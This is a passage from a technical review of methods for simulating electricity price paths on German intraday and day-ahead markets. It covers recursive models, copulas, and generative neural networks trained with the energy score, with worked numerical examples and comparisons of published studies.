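They also add updated wind and solar forecasts, power plant outages, and the slope of the merit order, which is the supply curve formed by ranking power plants from cheapest to most expensive. If $S(D)$ is the price at which supply meets a demand of $D$, the slope is

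$$\frac{S(D+q)-S(D-q)}{2q}.$$

With $q$ = 2,000 megawatt-hours and prices of 60 and 40 euros at the two ends, the slope is 0.005. Losing 1,000 megawatt-hours of wind power would raise the price by about 5 euros. Hirsch and Ziel estimate the curve from the bids in the day-ahead auction, which are public before the simulation starts.

The slope was one of the main drivers of volatility, and a steep curve also made the tails heavier. Volatility rose as delivery approached, and again when cross-border order books closed an hour before delivery. No input predicted the skewness. Only the most recent price change helped to predict the mean, and only in some hours. News about wind, sun and outages didn't help, which suggests that the market price already reflects it.

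The test ran to July 2020 and included some extreme prices. The model with Johnson's distribution had an energy score of 17.127, a statistically significant improvement of 0.8% over the naive ensemble's 17.271. The model's intervals were again too wide, with 62.8% of prices inside the 50% interval and 94.7% inside the 90% interval.

The skewed Student-t version scored 28.247. Most of its poor score came from the delivery hour starting at 6:00, after price changes of more than 2,000 euros on 11 March 2020. The root mean squared error of its average path was 109.7 euros, compared with 6.6 for the Johnson version. A forecaster who refits a model every day should therefore check the new parameters before using them, because extreme price changes from one morning can stay in the training window for a year.

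These results don't show whether the extra inputs improve on the earlier model, because Hirsch and Ziel did not benchmark against it and the two studies' energy scores come from different periods.

One benchmark used only data from the current trading session. It was a standard time-series model (ARIMA), fitted to each product's price changes between the opening of trading and the start of the simulation. Its 90% interval contained only 71% of prices. Trading is busier and more volatile in the last three hours of a session, so the final hours of past days are a better guide to them than the early part of the same session.

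Most of this research covers only those final hours. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026) lists six studies of German intraday price paths, five of which start the forecast about three hours before delivery. Starting then is too late for a battery operator who makes decisions all day.

The exception is *Multivariate Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2023), which simulates all 24 delivery hours together, starting the day before, and links their price changes with a copula. The simulation for delivery at 18:00 takes 106 steps of 15 minutes. Linking the hours improved the forecasts, but letting the strength of the links vary over time added little. The test year was 2022, when the standard deviation of 15-minute price changes was 13.1 euros, three times its 2020 level.

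### Continuous-time models

A continuous-time model describes the price at every moment, which lets the forecaster choose any step length. The usual building block is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random quantity that is always pulled back towards zero:

$$dX_t = -\theta X_t\,dt + dW_t.$$

The term $dW_t$ is a continuous stream of normal shocks, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the pull. If $\theta$ is 0.1 per hour, about 90% of a deviation remains after one hour on average and 9% after a day. The value after a step of length $s$ has a known normal distribution,

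$$X_{t+s}\mid X_t \sim N\!\left(e^{-\theta s}X_t,\ \frac{1-e^{-2\theta s}}{2\theta}\right),$$

so simulating in long steps introduces no approximation error.

This pull makes sense for prices across delivery periods, because a cold spell or a plant failure eventually ends. It makes less sense for the price of a single delivery hour during trading. If traders could see that the price was about to return to normal, they would trade on it immediately.

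An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process alone can't produce price spikes. *A Comparative Study of Factor Models for Different Periods* (2023) describes several alternatives for electricity spot prices. The Schwartz/Smith model has no jumps and applies to the logarithm of the price, which rules out negative prices. The Meyer-Brandis/Tankov model applies to the price itself and adds a component that jumps and then decays. Jumps make a model harder to fit because the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy observations, doesn't work with them.

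Polynomial models produce spikes without jumps by passing a smooth random factor through an increasing polynomial. For example, $\Psi(z) = (z+z^3)/2$ turns a factor of 1 into a price deviation of 1, and a factor of 3 into a deviation of 15. *Polynomial processes for power prices* (2017) fits such models to daily prices in Alberta from 1998 to 2000. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better), fell from −4,055 for a straight line to −4,951 for a cubic, but only slightly further, to −5,023, for a polynomial of degree five.

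These models also give expected prices without simulation. For the process above, the expected square at a later time is

$$E[X_{t+s}^2\mid X_t=x] = e^{-2\theta s}x^2 + \frac{1-e^{-2\theta s}}{2\theta},$$

which is again a polynomial of degree two in $x$. The same holds for higher powers, so a computer can find the expected price with a few matrix operations.

In *Joint Electricity Price and Load Forecasting for Data Center Battery Dispatch*, Van Ham, Liu and Wang (2026) apply this approach to German intraday prices. They model the price as the sum of a daily and weekly pattern and a polynomial of up to three factors, which they re-estimate every 15 minutes from new quotations. They use the expected prices to schedule a battery and simulated paths to estimate how much its savings could vary.

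In 1,000 simulated paths for five test days, the average price was 116.2 euros, close to the observed 117.6. The standard deviation was 67.9 euros, against 53.5 observed, so the simulated prices varied 27% more than the real ones. If the simulated standard deviation was calculated across all the paths together, some of this gap would appear even with a perfect model, because the calculation would also include differences between the paths' averages. Five days are too few to tell whether the model makes prices too variable. The study also doesn't compare the paths with a naive ensemble.

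### Errors and unknown inputs at later steps

In a recursion, small errors add up. If the model overstates every change by 0.05 euros, the price at step 31 is 1.55 euros too high on average.

Errors in the scale can also compound from step to step. In the earlier example, with normal shocks, the long-run average scale is $0.5/(1-0.4\times 0.8)$, or about 0.73. If the forecaster estimates the coefficient as 0.6 instead of 0.4, the average rises by 31%, to 0.96. With a coefficient above about 1.25, the average scale grows without limit. A simple check is to simulate far more steps than necessary and see whether the spread of the changes stabilizes.

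A model that predicts one step accurately can still have these problems. The forecaster fits the model to real price histories, but from the second step on, the model's inputs include simulated prices. A path can reach a situation that the training data barely cover, such as several huge changes in a row, where the fitted equations may be badly wrong.

The other difficulty is that some inputs have unknown future values. Each simulated step supplies the past price changes that later steps need, and the time to delivery is known in advance, but wind forecasts keep changing over the period being simulated. Hirsch and Ziel use only forecasts available 185 minutes before delivery (8:55 for delivery at noon) and hold them fixed along the path.

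Holding an input fixed in the simulation is safe as long as it was also held fixed when the model was fitted. The estimated scale of the random price changes then includes the effect of later information about wind. If the forecaster instead trains the model on wind forecasts updated at every step and holds them fixed only in the simulation, the spread of the simulated paths will be too narrow.

A more ambitious option is to simulate the extra inputs too. Narajewski and Ziel suggest traded volume and the prices of neighbouring hours as candidates, but warn that errors could easily accumulate. Each new input needs its own model, and that model's errors enter the price forecast at every later step.

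### Chained and separate forecasts

The alternative to a recursion is to forecast every step directly from what is known at the start. Puć and Janczura compared the two approaches using support vector regression. In the separate version, each step has its own model, $\hat y(h) = f_h(x)$, where $x$ is the information available at the start. In the chained version, each model also receives the earlier forecasts:

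$$\hat y(h) = f_h\big(x, \hat y(1), \dots, \hat y(h-1)\big).$$

They then built ensembles by adding past error paths to these forecasts.

| Historical simulation, full window | Median error, separate | Median error, chained | CRPS, separate | CRPS, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past error paths | 4.955 | 4.982 | 2.049 | 2.026 |
| Selected subset of error paths | 5.020 | 5.045 | 1.993 | 2.063 |

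Chaining improved the CRPS by about 1% when the ensemble used all past error paths and worsened it by 3.5% when it used a selected subset. The median path was less accurate with chaining in every configuration they tried. They therefore kept the separate models, which are also simpler.

This is evidence against chaining point forecasts, but it has little bearing on recursive simulation. The first forecast $\hat y(1)$ is calculated from $x$, so passing it to the next model adds no information. In a recursive simulation, the next step receives a random draw, which differs from path to path and can change the scale of all later steps. The comparison also relied on the median error and the CRPS, neither of which measures the dependence between steps that chaining is meant to capture.

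## Joining separate forecasts into paths with a copula

A forecaster who models each time step separately gets a price distribution for every step but no paths. Historical simulation produces paths by adding whole past error paths to a point forecast. A copula is more flexible because the forecaster can build each step's marginal distribution by any method and then add the dependence between steps.

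### Sklar's theorem

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) of a price is its position in the forecast distribution, $U_h = F_h(y(h))$. A PIT value of 0.9 means that the forecast gave a 90% probability to prices at or below the one observed. If a continuous forecast is calibrated, its PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the price distribution. Converting prices to PIT values therefore removes the marginals and leaves only the dependence. A *copula* is the joint distribution of the PIT values:

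$$C(u_1,\dots,u_H) = P(U_1\le u_1,\dots,U_H\le u_H).$$

By Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_H) = C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_H(x_H)\big).$$

Weill and Dumas (2023) point out in *Deep Generative Methods for Producing Forecast Trajectories in Power Systems* that a joint distribution with continuous marginals has only one copula. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution.

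With two steps, for example, $C(0.1, 0.1)$ is the chance that both prices are in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions. It is 1% if the prices are independent, 10% if they are always at the same percentile, and zero if they are always at opposite percentiles.

The theorem also allows estimation in two stages. *Neural Inference Functions for Margins for Time Series Copula Models* (Fynn, Gunawan and Zammit-Mangion, 2026) describes the classical version, which fits each marginal first and then fits the copula to the resulting PIT values. This is much easier than estimating everything at once, and with enough data it still finds the right parameters if the model is correct.

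### The Gaussian copula step by step

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from a multivariate normal distribution. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each past day $i$ and step $h$, take the marginal forecast for that day and compute the PIT value of the observed price, $u_{i,h} = F_{i,h}(y_i(h))$.
2. Convert it to a *normal score*, $z_{i,h} = \Phi^{-1}(u_{i,h})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A PIT value of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
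3. Calculate the correlation matrix $R$ of the normal scores across the past days.
4. Draw a set of correlated normal values $(Z_1,\dots,Z_H)$ with correlation matrix $R$.
5. Convert each value back to a price with today's marginal, $\hat y(h) = F_h^{-1}(\Phi(Z_h))$.

Repeating steps 4 and 5 produces as many paths as the forecaster wants.

Suppose the normal scores at two time steps have a correlation of 0.8. To generate a correlated pair, the computer draws two independent normal values $W_1$ and $W_2$ and sets $Z_1 = W_1$ and $Z_2 = 0.8\,W_1 + 0.6\,W_2$. If $W_1 = 1.0$ and $W_2 = -0.5$, the scores are 1.0 and 0.5.

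| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| Today's marginal | Uniform from 30 to 70 | Uniform from 20 to 80 |
| Price | 30 + 40 × 0.841 = 63.6 | 20 + 60 × 0.691 = 61.5 |

If the steps were independent, the second score would have been −0.5 and the second price 38.5. The correlation raises the second price because the first one was high.

### The LQC method

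Serafin, Marcjasz and Weron (2022), in *Trading on short-term path forecasts of intraday electricity prices*, apply this procedure to the German intraday market. The name of their method, LQC, stands for LASSO, quantile regression and copula. Chen and colleagues use it as a benchmark, with these settings for each delivery hour:

1. **LASSO** produces the same point forecasts as in the LASSO bootstrap, using the preceding 396 days.
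2. **Quantile regression** turns each point forecast into 99 percentiles, using 120 days of past forecasts and prices.
3. **A Gaussian copula**, estimated over another 120 days, joins the ten distributions into paths.

Quantile regression fits a separate line for each percentile $\tau$,

$$q_\tau = a_\tau + b_\tau\,\hat y.$$

For the 90th percentile, each euro the price is above the line adds 0.9 to the total penalty, and each euro it is below adds 0.1. The line with the lowest total penalty has about 10% of the observed prices above it. Because every percentile has its own slope, the distribution can widen as the point forecast rises, whereas resampled errors have the same size at every forecast level. If the 10th percentile is $0.9\,\hat y$ and the 90th is $1.1\,\hat y$, the interval between them is 8 euros wide at a forecast of 40 and 20 euros wide at 100.

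Separately fitted percentiles can come out in the wrong order, for instance with the 60th below the 59th. Sorting them fixes this. The method then interpolates between the percentiles and extends the distribution to minimum and maximum prices.

The three windows add up to 636 days, the same length of history that the LASSO bootstrap needs. The estimates are least reliable in the tails. If the regression for each delivery hour uses 120 days, only about one of them lies above the 99th percentile, so the estimate of that percentile depends heavily on a single day.

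### Neural networks as a source of marginals

A distributional neural network replaces the first two stages of LQC and outputs a complete price distribution rather than a single price. In *Trading on short-term path forecasts of intraday electricity prices. Part II*, Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron (2023) train a network with two hidden layers to produce the four parameters of Johnson's $S_U$ distribution. They adjust its weights to make the observed prices as probable as possible.

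The inputs are nearly the same as for LASSO, plus a number that identifies the subperiod. This lets one network learn from all hours and subperiods together, giving it about 105,000 examples from 364 days, compared with 364 for each LASSO model. Training starts from random weights, so the researchers train five networks and average their percentiles. They then join the marginals with a Gaussian copula estimated over 91 days.

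This method scored better than LQC on almost every measure in their test. It also avoids the problem of scarce data in the tails, because it calculates the extreme percentiles from a Johnson's distribution fitted to all the data. But if the tails of real prices have a different shape, the extreme percentiles will be wrong however much data the network is trained on.

The same procedure works for the 24 hourly prices of the day-ahead auction. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) builds a marginal distribution for each hour, either from four LASSO forecasts and quantile regression or from a Student-t distribution with varying parameters. In both cases, a Gaussian copula joins the hours into price paths for scheduling pumps.

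### Linking price changes instead of prices

Narajewski and Ziel used a copula in two of their benchmark models, but applied it to the 31 price changes along a path rather than to the prices. For each delivery hour, they fitted 99 quantile regressions at each of the 31 steps, using only information available at the start of the path. One model joined the changes with a Gaussian copula, and the other treated them as independent.

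The energy score was 16.536 with the Gaussian copula and 16.595 with independent changes, a difference of 0.4%. The variogram score, which compares price differences between pairs of steps, was 3.7% better with the Gaussian copula, but the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only means and covariances, was better with independent changes.

Dependence matters even though the difference is small. Independent changes already add up to strongly dependent prices, and in a market close to weak-form efficiency, successive changes have almost no correlation for a copula to model. When Narajewski and Ziel made the *prices* in their best model independent and left the marginals unchanged, the energy score worsened by 6%, to 16.925.

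A Gaussian copula also misses volatility clustering, the main dependence between price changes. Clustering links the sizes of changes but not their directions, so their correlation can be zero. In a Gaussian copula, zero correlation means independence.

Both copula benchmarks scored roughly 1% worse than the naive ensemble. The marginal forecasts were much of the problem, because the median path's error was about 3% larger than the naive ensemble's.

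When the copula links price changes, it also affects the marginal distributions of the later prices, because the variance of a sum depends on the correlations between its parts. If 31 changes each have a standard deviation of 1 euro, the final price has a standard deviation of 5.6 euros when the changes are independent and 7.0 euros when every pair has a correlation of just 0.02.

### When the correlation matrix is wrong

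**Poor marginals distort the correlation.** Suppose the normal scores at two steps should have a correlation of 0.5. On some days the marginal forecasts are too high at both steps, and on others too low at both. If this shared error adds 0.5 to the variance of each score, the estimated correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.5+0.5}{1+0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

A forecaster who later improves the marginals but keeps the old matrix will get paths that move together too closely. The problem is visible in the normal scores, whose variance is 1.5 instead of 1.

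A single extreme day can similarly distort the correlation estimate. If the true correlation is zero, but on one of 120 days both prices land six standard deviations above the mean of a normal forecast, that day alone raises the estimate to about 0.23. A simple protection is to rank the PIT values at each step and calculate the normal scores from the ranks. The highest of 120 values then gets a score of 2.4 instead of 6, and the day adds only about 0.05 to the estimate.

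Chen and colleagues' formula for LQC uses the covariance matrix of the scores rather than their correlation matrix. The two are equal if the marginals are calibrated. If the marginals are so narrow that the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, then 8.5% of simulated prices exceed the forecast's 95th percentile instead of 5%. This partly corrects the marginals, but a forecaster may expect the paths to keep the original ones.

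**One matrix mixes different conditions.** Sklar's theorem applies to today's joint distribution, and today's copula need not be the same as last month's. Suppose the correlation between two prices is 0.9 on half of all days and 0.3 on the rest. The pooled estimate is 0.6, which is wrong every day. With normal marginals of equal width, the standard deviation of the simulated price difference is twice what it should be on days with a correlation of 0.9, and about a quarter too low on days with 0.3. A check on all days together may miss this error, but the forecaster can detect it by comparing simulated and observed price differences separately for, say, windy and calm days.

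**Paths with more steps need more data.** A path with $H$ steps has $H(H-1)/2$ correlations between pairs of steps, or 45 for ten steps and 465 for 31. If the true correlations are zero, each estimate from 120 days of data has a standard error of about 0.09, and about two of 45 estimates will fall outside ±0.18 by chance.

The day-ahead auction now sets 96 quarter-hourly prices, which have 4,560 pairwise correlations. If the estimation window has fewer days than the path has steps, some combinations of the normal scores don't vary at all in the simulation. A program that schedules a battery may then treat certain trades as almost free of risk only because the sample was small.

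One remedy is to give the matrix a simpler structure. Fynn and colleagues build it from a few common factors,

$$R = D\,(GG^\top + I)\,D,$$

where each row of $G$ contains one variable's sensitivity to the factors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the diagonal matrix $D$ rescales the result so that every variance is 1. With two factors, 96 prices need 191 parameters instead of 4,560.

### Extremes that occur together

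Even with the right correlation, a Gaussian copula makes joint extremes too rare if real prices tend to spike together. The table shows, for a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8, the chance that one of two prices exceeds a high percentile of its distribution when the other exceeds the same percentile of its own.

| Percentile | Chance that the second price also exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 95th | 50% |
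| 99th | 38% |
| 99.9th | 26% |
| Limit at the extreme | 0% |

This limit, called *tail dependence*, is zero for any Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1. A plant operator who uses such a copula and must buy power for several hours could therefore underestimate the risk that prices will be extremely high in all of them.

The Student-t copula corrects this with one extra random number per path. After drawing the correlated normal values, the computer divides all of them by the same random factor:

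$$T_h = \frac{Z_h}{\sqrt{W/\nu}},$$

where $W$ has a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The Student-t distribution function then converts each $T_h$ to a probability. When $W$ happens to be small, every value on the path moves further from the centre, much as one turbulent day affects all prices. With $\nu = 4$ and a correlation of 0.8, the limit in the table becomes 49% instead of zero. Even with zero correlation it is about 8%, so this copula can link the sizes of price changes without linking their directions.

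The Student-t copula treats crashes and spikes alike and has one $\nu$ for all pairs of steps. A vine copula is more flexible because it builds the joint distribution out of two-variable copulas. For three steps, the density is

$$c(u_1,u_2,u_3) = c_{12}(u_1,u_2)\; c_{23}(u_2,u_3)\; c_{13|2}(u_{1|2},u_{3|2}).$$

The first two parts link neighbouring steps. The last describes any dependence between steps 1 and 3 that remains once the price at step 2 is known. Here $u_{1|2}$ and $u_{3|2}$ are the PIT values for steps 1 and 3 given that price. Each part can be a different type of copula, including one in which prices spike together but don't crash together.

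A full vine for 31 steps has 465 two-variable copulas, as many as there are correlations, and each may have several parameters. Keeping only the copulas between neighbouring steps reduces the number to 30, but assumes that earlier prices don't matter once the latest one is known.

Past data may not be enough to show which copula is best. In a 120-day window, the first price exceeds its 95th percentile on only about six days, far too few to tell whether the second price also exceeds its own 95th percentile on 50% or 60% of such days. Forecasters need a longer history or pooled data from similar hours to estimate tail dependence.

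### Borrowing the order of past days

With an empirical copula, the forecaster doesn't have to choose a formula. The best-known method, the Schaake shuffle, comes from weather forecasting. It draws samples from each of today's marginals and arranges them in the same rank order as past observations or past forecast errors. This example uses three past days and three price samples for each step.

| Past day | Errors at steps 1 and 2 | Ranks (1 = lowest) | Resulting path |
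|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6, −1 | 1, 2 | 45, 52 |
| B | +1, −4 | 2, 1 | 50, 40 |
| C | +5, +7 | 3, 3 | 58, 70 |

Today's samples are 45, 50 and 58 for step 1 and 40, 52 and 70 for step 2. Day A had the lowest error at step 1 and the middle one at step 2, so its path takes the samples with the same ranks, 45 and then 52.

The shuffle takes only the order from the past, and the spread comes from today's marginals. Historical simulation would add the past errors themselves, so an unusually uncertain day would get the same spread as any other. However, the shuffle needs one past day for each path, unless the forecaster repeats it with new samples and accepts the same few rank patterns. These patterns also don't depend on today's conditions unless the forecaster chooses past days that resemble today.

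*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) applies the shuffle to electricity demand, using the ranks of past forecast errors to arrange 200 paths.

Ensemble copula coupling joins separate forecasts into paths using the rank order of a current ensemble. Weather services run their models many times with slightly different starting conditions. The runs often have biased or overly narrow marginals, but their rank order contains information about how today's weather may develop. At each time step, the method replaces the runs' values with samples from corrected marginals and keeps the runs in the same order. A price forecaster could run a price model on each weather scenario and use the rank order of the resulting prices in the same way. This works only if the original ensemble has realistic dependence across time.

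Reordering is also useful for comparing copulas. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) draws 2,500 prices for each of 24 hours on 1,831 days and arranges the same prices according to different copulas. Any difference in a battery's earnings must therefore come from the dependence between hours. If each copula used fresh draws, a few outliers could determine the result, especially for a strategy that focuses on the worst 250 paths.

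### Linking delivery hours

Hirsch and Ziel model all 24 delivery hours and use a copula to link the price changes of different hours at the same moment of trading, whereas the copulas described so far link the steps of one path. Each hour's path starts from its day-ahead price. In the training data, correlations were especially high among the night hours and among the afternoon peak hours.

The dependence between hours matters for a battery, which buys in one hour and sells in another. Suppose the prices of two delivery hours can each still change, with a standard deviation of 10 euros. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 14.1 euros if they move independently, but only 6.3 euros if their correlation is 0.8. Simulating the hours independently would therefore give the operator many profitable price gaps that rarely occur in the real market. Hirsch and Ziel warn that storage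 studies that neglect this dependence may give overly optimistic results.

Estimation is harder because some 15-minute intervals have no trade, so the price change is exactly zero with positive probability. Its PIT value therefore jumps at zero, and the copula is no longer unique. The researchers fill this jump with random numbers. If a negative change has a probability of 45% and a zero change 10%, they give each zero a random PIT value between 0.45 and 0.55.

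The contracts also stop trading at different times, so some pairs of hours have more data in common than others. Hirsch and Ziel therefore estimate each correlation separately. The resulting matrix can be inconsistent, for example if hour A moves closely with both B and C while B and C appear to move in opposite directions. The forecaster must check for this and adjust the matrix before using it to draw samples.

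Hirsch and Ziel found that letting the correlations vary improved the forecasts only a little, but they let them vary only with the time since trading opened. Their result doesn't show whether correlations change with wind, sun or demand.

### Dependence that varies with market conditions

In *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hirsch (2025) lets the dependence itself vary with such inputs. The model covers the 24 hourly prices of the German day-ahead auction. The errors from a standard LASSO regression of these prices are still strongly correlated, especially around noon. Hirsch knew of only two earlier studies that modelled and evaluated this dependence. One used the Schaake shuffle, and the other a neural network that generates the copula.

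The difficulty is that regressions for individual correlations can easily produce an impossible matrix. The model therefore predicts the entries of a triangular matrix from which it builds the covariances. With two hours, the forecast errors are

$$\varepsilon_1 = a\,W_1, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = b\,W_1 + c\,W_2.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.8$ and $c = 0.6$, the correlation is 0.8, as in the earlier worked draw. If a change in the wind forecast lowers $b$ to 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.45. Any value of $b$ gives a valid covariance matrix as long as $a$ and $c$ are positive.

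For 24 hours, the triangular matrix has 300 entries, each with its own regression on inputs such as expected demand net of wind and solar output. Hirsch limits the complexity by using LASSO in each regression and by adding links between hours in stages. The estimation starts with independent hours, then links neighbouring hours, then hours two apart, and so on, and can stop when further links no longer improve the fit enough. A version with a few common factors needs even fewer parameters.

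Refitting so many regressions every day would be slow, so the *online* algorithm updates its estimates with each new day's prices without going back to the old data. This makes the method practical on an ordinary laptop. A forgetting factor can gradually reduce the influence of older days.

In a test on 1,831 days from the end of 2018 to 2023, which included the energy crisis, the model produced well-calibrated prediction bands for the whole day. It did well on the variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores but had mixed results on other measures. One possible reason is that it allows less choice of marginals than a copula does. The model assumes a multivariate normal or Student-t distribution, so every hour must have a symmetric marginal, and in the Student-t version all 24 hours share the same degrees of freedom.

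## Training a neural network on a score for whole paths

Unlike Hirsch's model, an *implicit generative network* doesn't assume a normal or Student-t distribution. It is a function $g_\theta$ that takes market data $x$ and a list of random numbers $z$, and returns one complete path:

$$\hat y^{(m)} = g_\theta\big(x, z^{(m)}\big).$$

With the market data held fixed, each new draw of $z$ gives another path, so 1,000 draws give an ensemble of 1,000 paths. "Implicit" means the network has no formula for the probability of a given path. Marcjasz and colleagues choose the weights $\theta$ that make the observed prices most probable, but the forecaster can't do that without such a formula. The forecaster must instead choose $\theta$ by scoring the generated paths.

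### Why the loss has two terms

For each past example, the network generates a batch of paths, and the loss compares them with the single path that occurred. The usual loss is the energy score, which is the average distance from the generated paths to the observed one, minus half the average distance between pairs of generated paths.

The following example shows what each term does. It has only one time step, and the price will be 40, 50 or 60 euros with equal probability.

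| Ensemble | Average distance to the outcome | Average distance between pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every price at 50 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| One third each at 40, 50 and 60 (correct) | 8.89 | 8.89 | 4.44 |
| Half at 30, half at 70 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

If the loss contained only the distance to the outcome, the first ensemble would score best. The network would learn to ignore its random numbers and return the same central path every time, which is a point forecast. Adding the spread term gives the correct ensemble the best score.

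The factor of one half matters too, because without it the network could lower its loss without limit by spreading the prices further apart. If the spread term had full weight, the correct ensemble would have a loss of 0, but an ensemble with prices at 0, 50 and 100 would have a loss of −8.9.

Checking whether a forecast distribution was right requires averaging the loss over many examples, because one outcome isn't enough to tell. The energy score is strictly proper, so the true distribution has the lowest expected loss.

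To improve the weights, the computer holds the random draws fixed and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss (the gradient). The first term of the loss pulls every generated path towards the observed one, and the second pushes the generated paths apart. A few generated paths per example are enough, because the estimated gradient is right on average. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues, 2021) used ten forecasts per example and found that three worked just as well.

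With so few paths, the average over pairs needs to exclude each path's zero distance from itself. Including these zeros makes the spread term too small by 2% with 50 paths and by a third with three, so the trained ensemble will be too narrow. With two paths per example, the first two ensembles in the table would have the same expected loss.

### Janke and Steinke's day-ahead model

Janke and Steinke (2020), in *Probabilistic multivariate electricity price forecasting using implicit generative ensemble post-processing*, applied this training method to the German-Austrian day-ahead auction, where each path consists of 24 hourly prices. They started with five point forecasts for every hour, from models that ranged from linear regression to boosted decision trees. All five models used expected demand net of wind and solar output. The generator adds random numbers to the average forecast $\bar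 x$:

$$\hat y = \alpha + \beta\odot\bar x + \gamma u + \omega v.$$

The first two terms correct the bias of the average forecast, separately for each hour. The vector $u$ has one random number per hour, drawn uniformly between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, where $\delta$ is half the range of the five forecasts. If the forecasts range from 40 to 48 euros, $\delta$ is 4. The vector $v$ has ten more random numbers, always between −1 and 1, for uncertainty that isn't reflected in the disagreement between forecasts. Through the matrices $\gamma$ and $\omega$, every random number affects all 24 hours, which makes the hourly prices dependent on one another.

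This generator is a linear model with 864 parameters and no hidden layers. Janke and Steinke kept it simple because forecasters often have little training data. They fitted the point forecasts to data from 2015, trained the generator on the forecasts for 2016 and tested it on 2017, moving the windows forward each day. Training used 25 paths per example and took about a minute on a laptop.

| Method | Energy score | CRPS |
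|---|---|---|
| Generator with noise scaled by forecast disagreement | 16.294 | 2.693 |
| Normal marginals of varying width, Gaussian copula | 16.410 | 2.704 |
| Quantile regression, Gaussian copula | 16.806 | 2.783 |
| Generator with noise of constant scale | 16.995 | 2.799 |
| Average forecast plus normal errors with fixed covariance | 17.261 | 2.866 |

The generator's energy score was 3% better than that of quantile regression with a copula, but only 0.7% better than that of the best copula method. Random variation in training doesn't explain the smaller gap, since the scores varied by less than 0.01 across ten runs. But Janke and Steinke tested only one year and did not report a significance test.

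Scaling the noise by forecast disagreement improved the generator's energy score by 4%, far more than its lead over the best copula method. That method also widens its marginals when the point forecasts disagree. Adjusting the spread on uncertain days therefore seems to have mattered more than replacing the copula.

### How inputs can change dependence

Scaling the noise can change how prices move together as well as how widely they vary. Suppose two prices share one random number $z_0$ and each has another of its own:

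$$y(1) = m_1 + \delta z_0 + z_1, \qquad y(2) = m_2 + \delta z_0 + z_2.$$

If all three random numbers are independent standard normal draws, the correlation between the prices is $\delta^2/(1+\delta^2)$, which is 0.2 when $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.8 when $\delta = 2$. A network that learns to raise $\delta$ when the wind forecast is uncertain will produce prices that vary more and are more strongly correlated. The correlation changes only if the noise scales change by different factors, so doubling all the noise in this example would leave it unchanged.

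Janke and Steinke later developed a nonlinear version for weather forecasts with Chen and Lerch, in *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022). It generates joint forecasts for groups of 5, 10 or 20 German weather stations. For wind speed at ten stations, it beat the best copula method by 6% on the energy score and 9% on the variogram score. Its forecasts for individual stations were also more accurate, so better modelling of the dependence between stations may not explain the whole improvement.

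The temperature results are more informative about dependence. The network's CRPS was about 4% worse than that of the best separate marginals, but its variogram score for ten stations was 6% better. This suggests that it captured the relationships between stations better than the copulas did. However, these relationships are between places, so the result may not carry over to relationships between the steps of a price path.

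### Chen and colleagues' intraday model

Chen and colleagues adapted the weather model to German intraday prices, with ten 15-minute steps per path. Their *conditional generative model* has three modules:

1. The history module takes 20 variables for each of 165 earlier hourly products, with delivery between one week and four hours before the target hour. They include subperiod prices, the ID3 index, the day-ahead price, and actual and forecast load and wind. The module condenses these 3,300 numbers into an intermediate prediction.
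2. The noise module draws 100 standard normal numbers. A neural network calculates a separate scale for each one from how much the prices of the 165 earlier products varied during trading.
3. The final module combines these results with the latest information, such as the most recent price of the target product, day-ahead prices, wind and load forecasts, and the time of day. It returns the ten prices of one path.

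The final module is nonlinear and receives the noise together with the market data, so the data can also change how a given random number affects the path. The same number could produce a steady rise on one day and a brief spike on another. LQC's single correlation matrix can't adjust to each day's data in this way.

One group of inputs needs checking before anyone reuses the model. For delivery at 18:00, the forecast starts at 15:00, but the published input list includes the last four subperiods of the product for delivery at 16:00. These cover trading from 15:00 to 16:00, so their prices would not yet exist. The text describes these inputs as already available, so the list may have the wrong subperiod numbers. But if the code uses the same numbers, the model was given future prices and its test results overstate its accuracy.

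A single network covers all 24 delivery hours, so the 630 training days provide 15,120 examples. Chen and colleagues set aside a random fifth of these for validation and stop training when the validation loss has not improved for ten passes through the data. They train ten networks from different random starting weights and draw 1,000 paths from each to get an ensemble of 10,000. Each network takes a few minutes to train on several processors.

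### Adding the best selling time to the loss

The energy score doesn't measure whether a trader would sell at the right time, so Chen and colleagues also trained a version with a custom loss. Each generated path votes for the step at which its price is highest. If $\tilde J$ is the step with the most votes and $J^{\text{obs}}$ is the step with the highest observed price, the loss is

$$\ell = (1-\omega)\,\frac{\text{ES}}{2} + \omega\,\frac{(\tilde J - J^{\text{obs}})^2}{100},$$

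where ES is the energy score and $\omega = 0.5$. If most paths peak at step 10 but the real price peaked at step 4, the second fraction is 0.36.

Training needs a gradient, but a tiny change in the weights moves every simulated price slightly and almost never changes which step wins the vote, so the gradient of the added term is almost always zero. Where the winner does change, the term jumps and has no gradient. Neither the article nor *Generative Machine Learning Methods for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasting* (Chen, 2025), the dissertation that contains an earlier version of it, explains how the training handled this.

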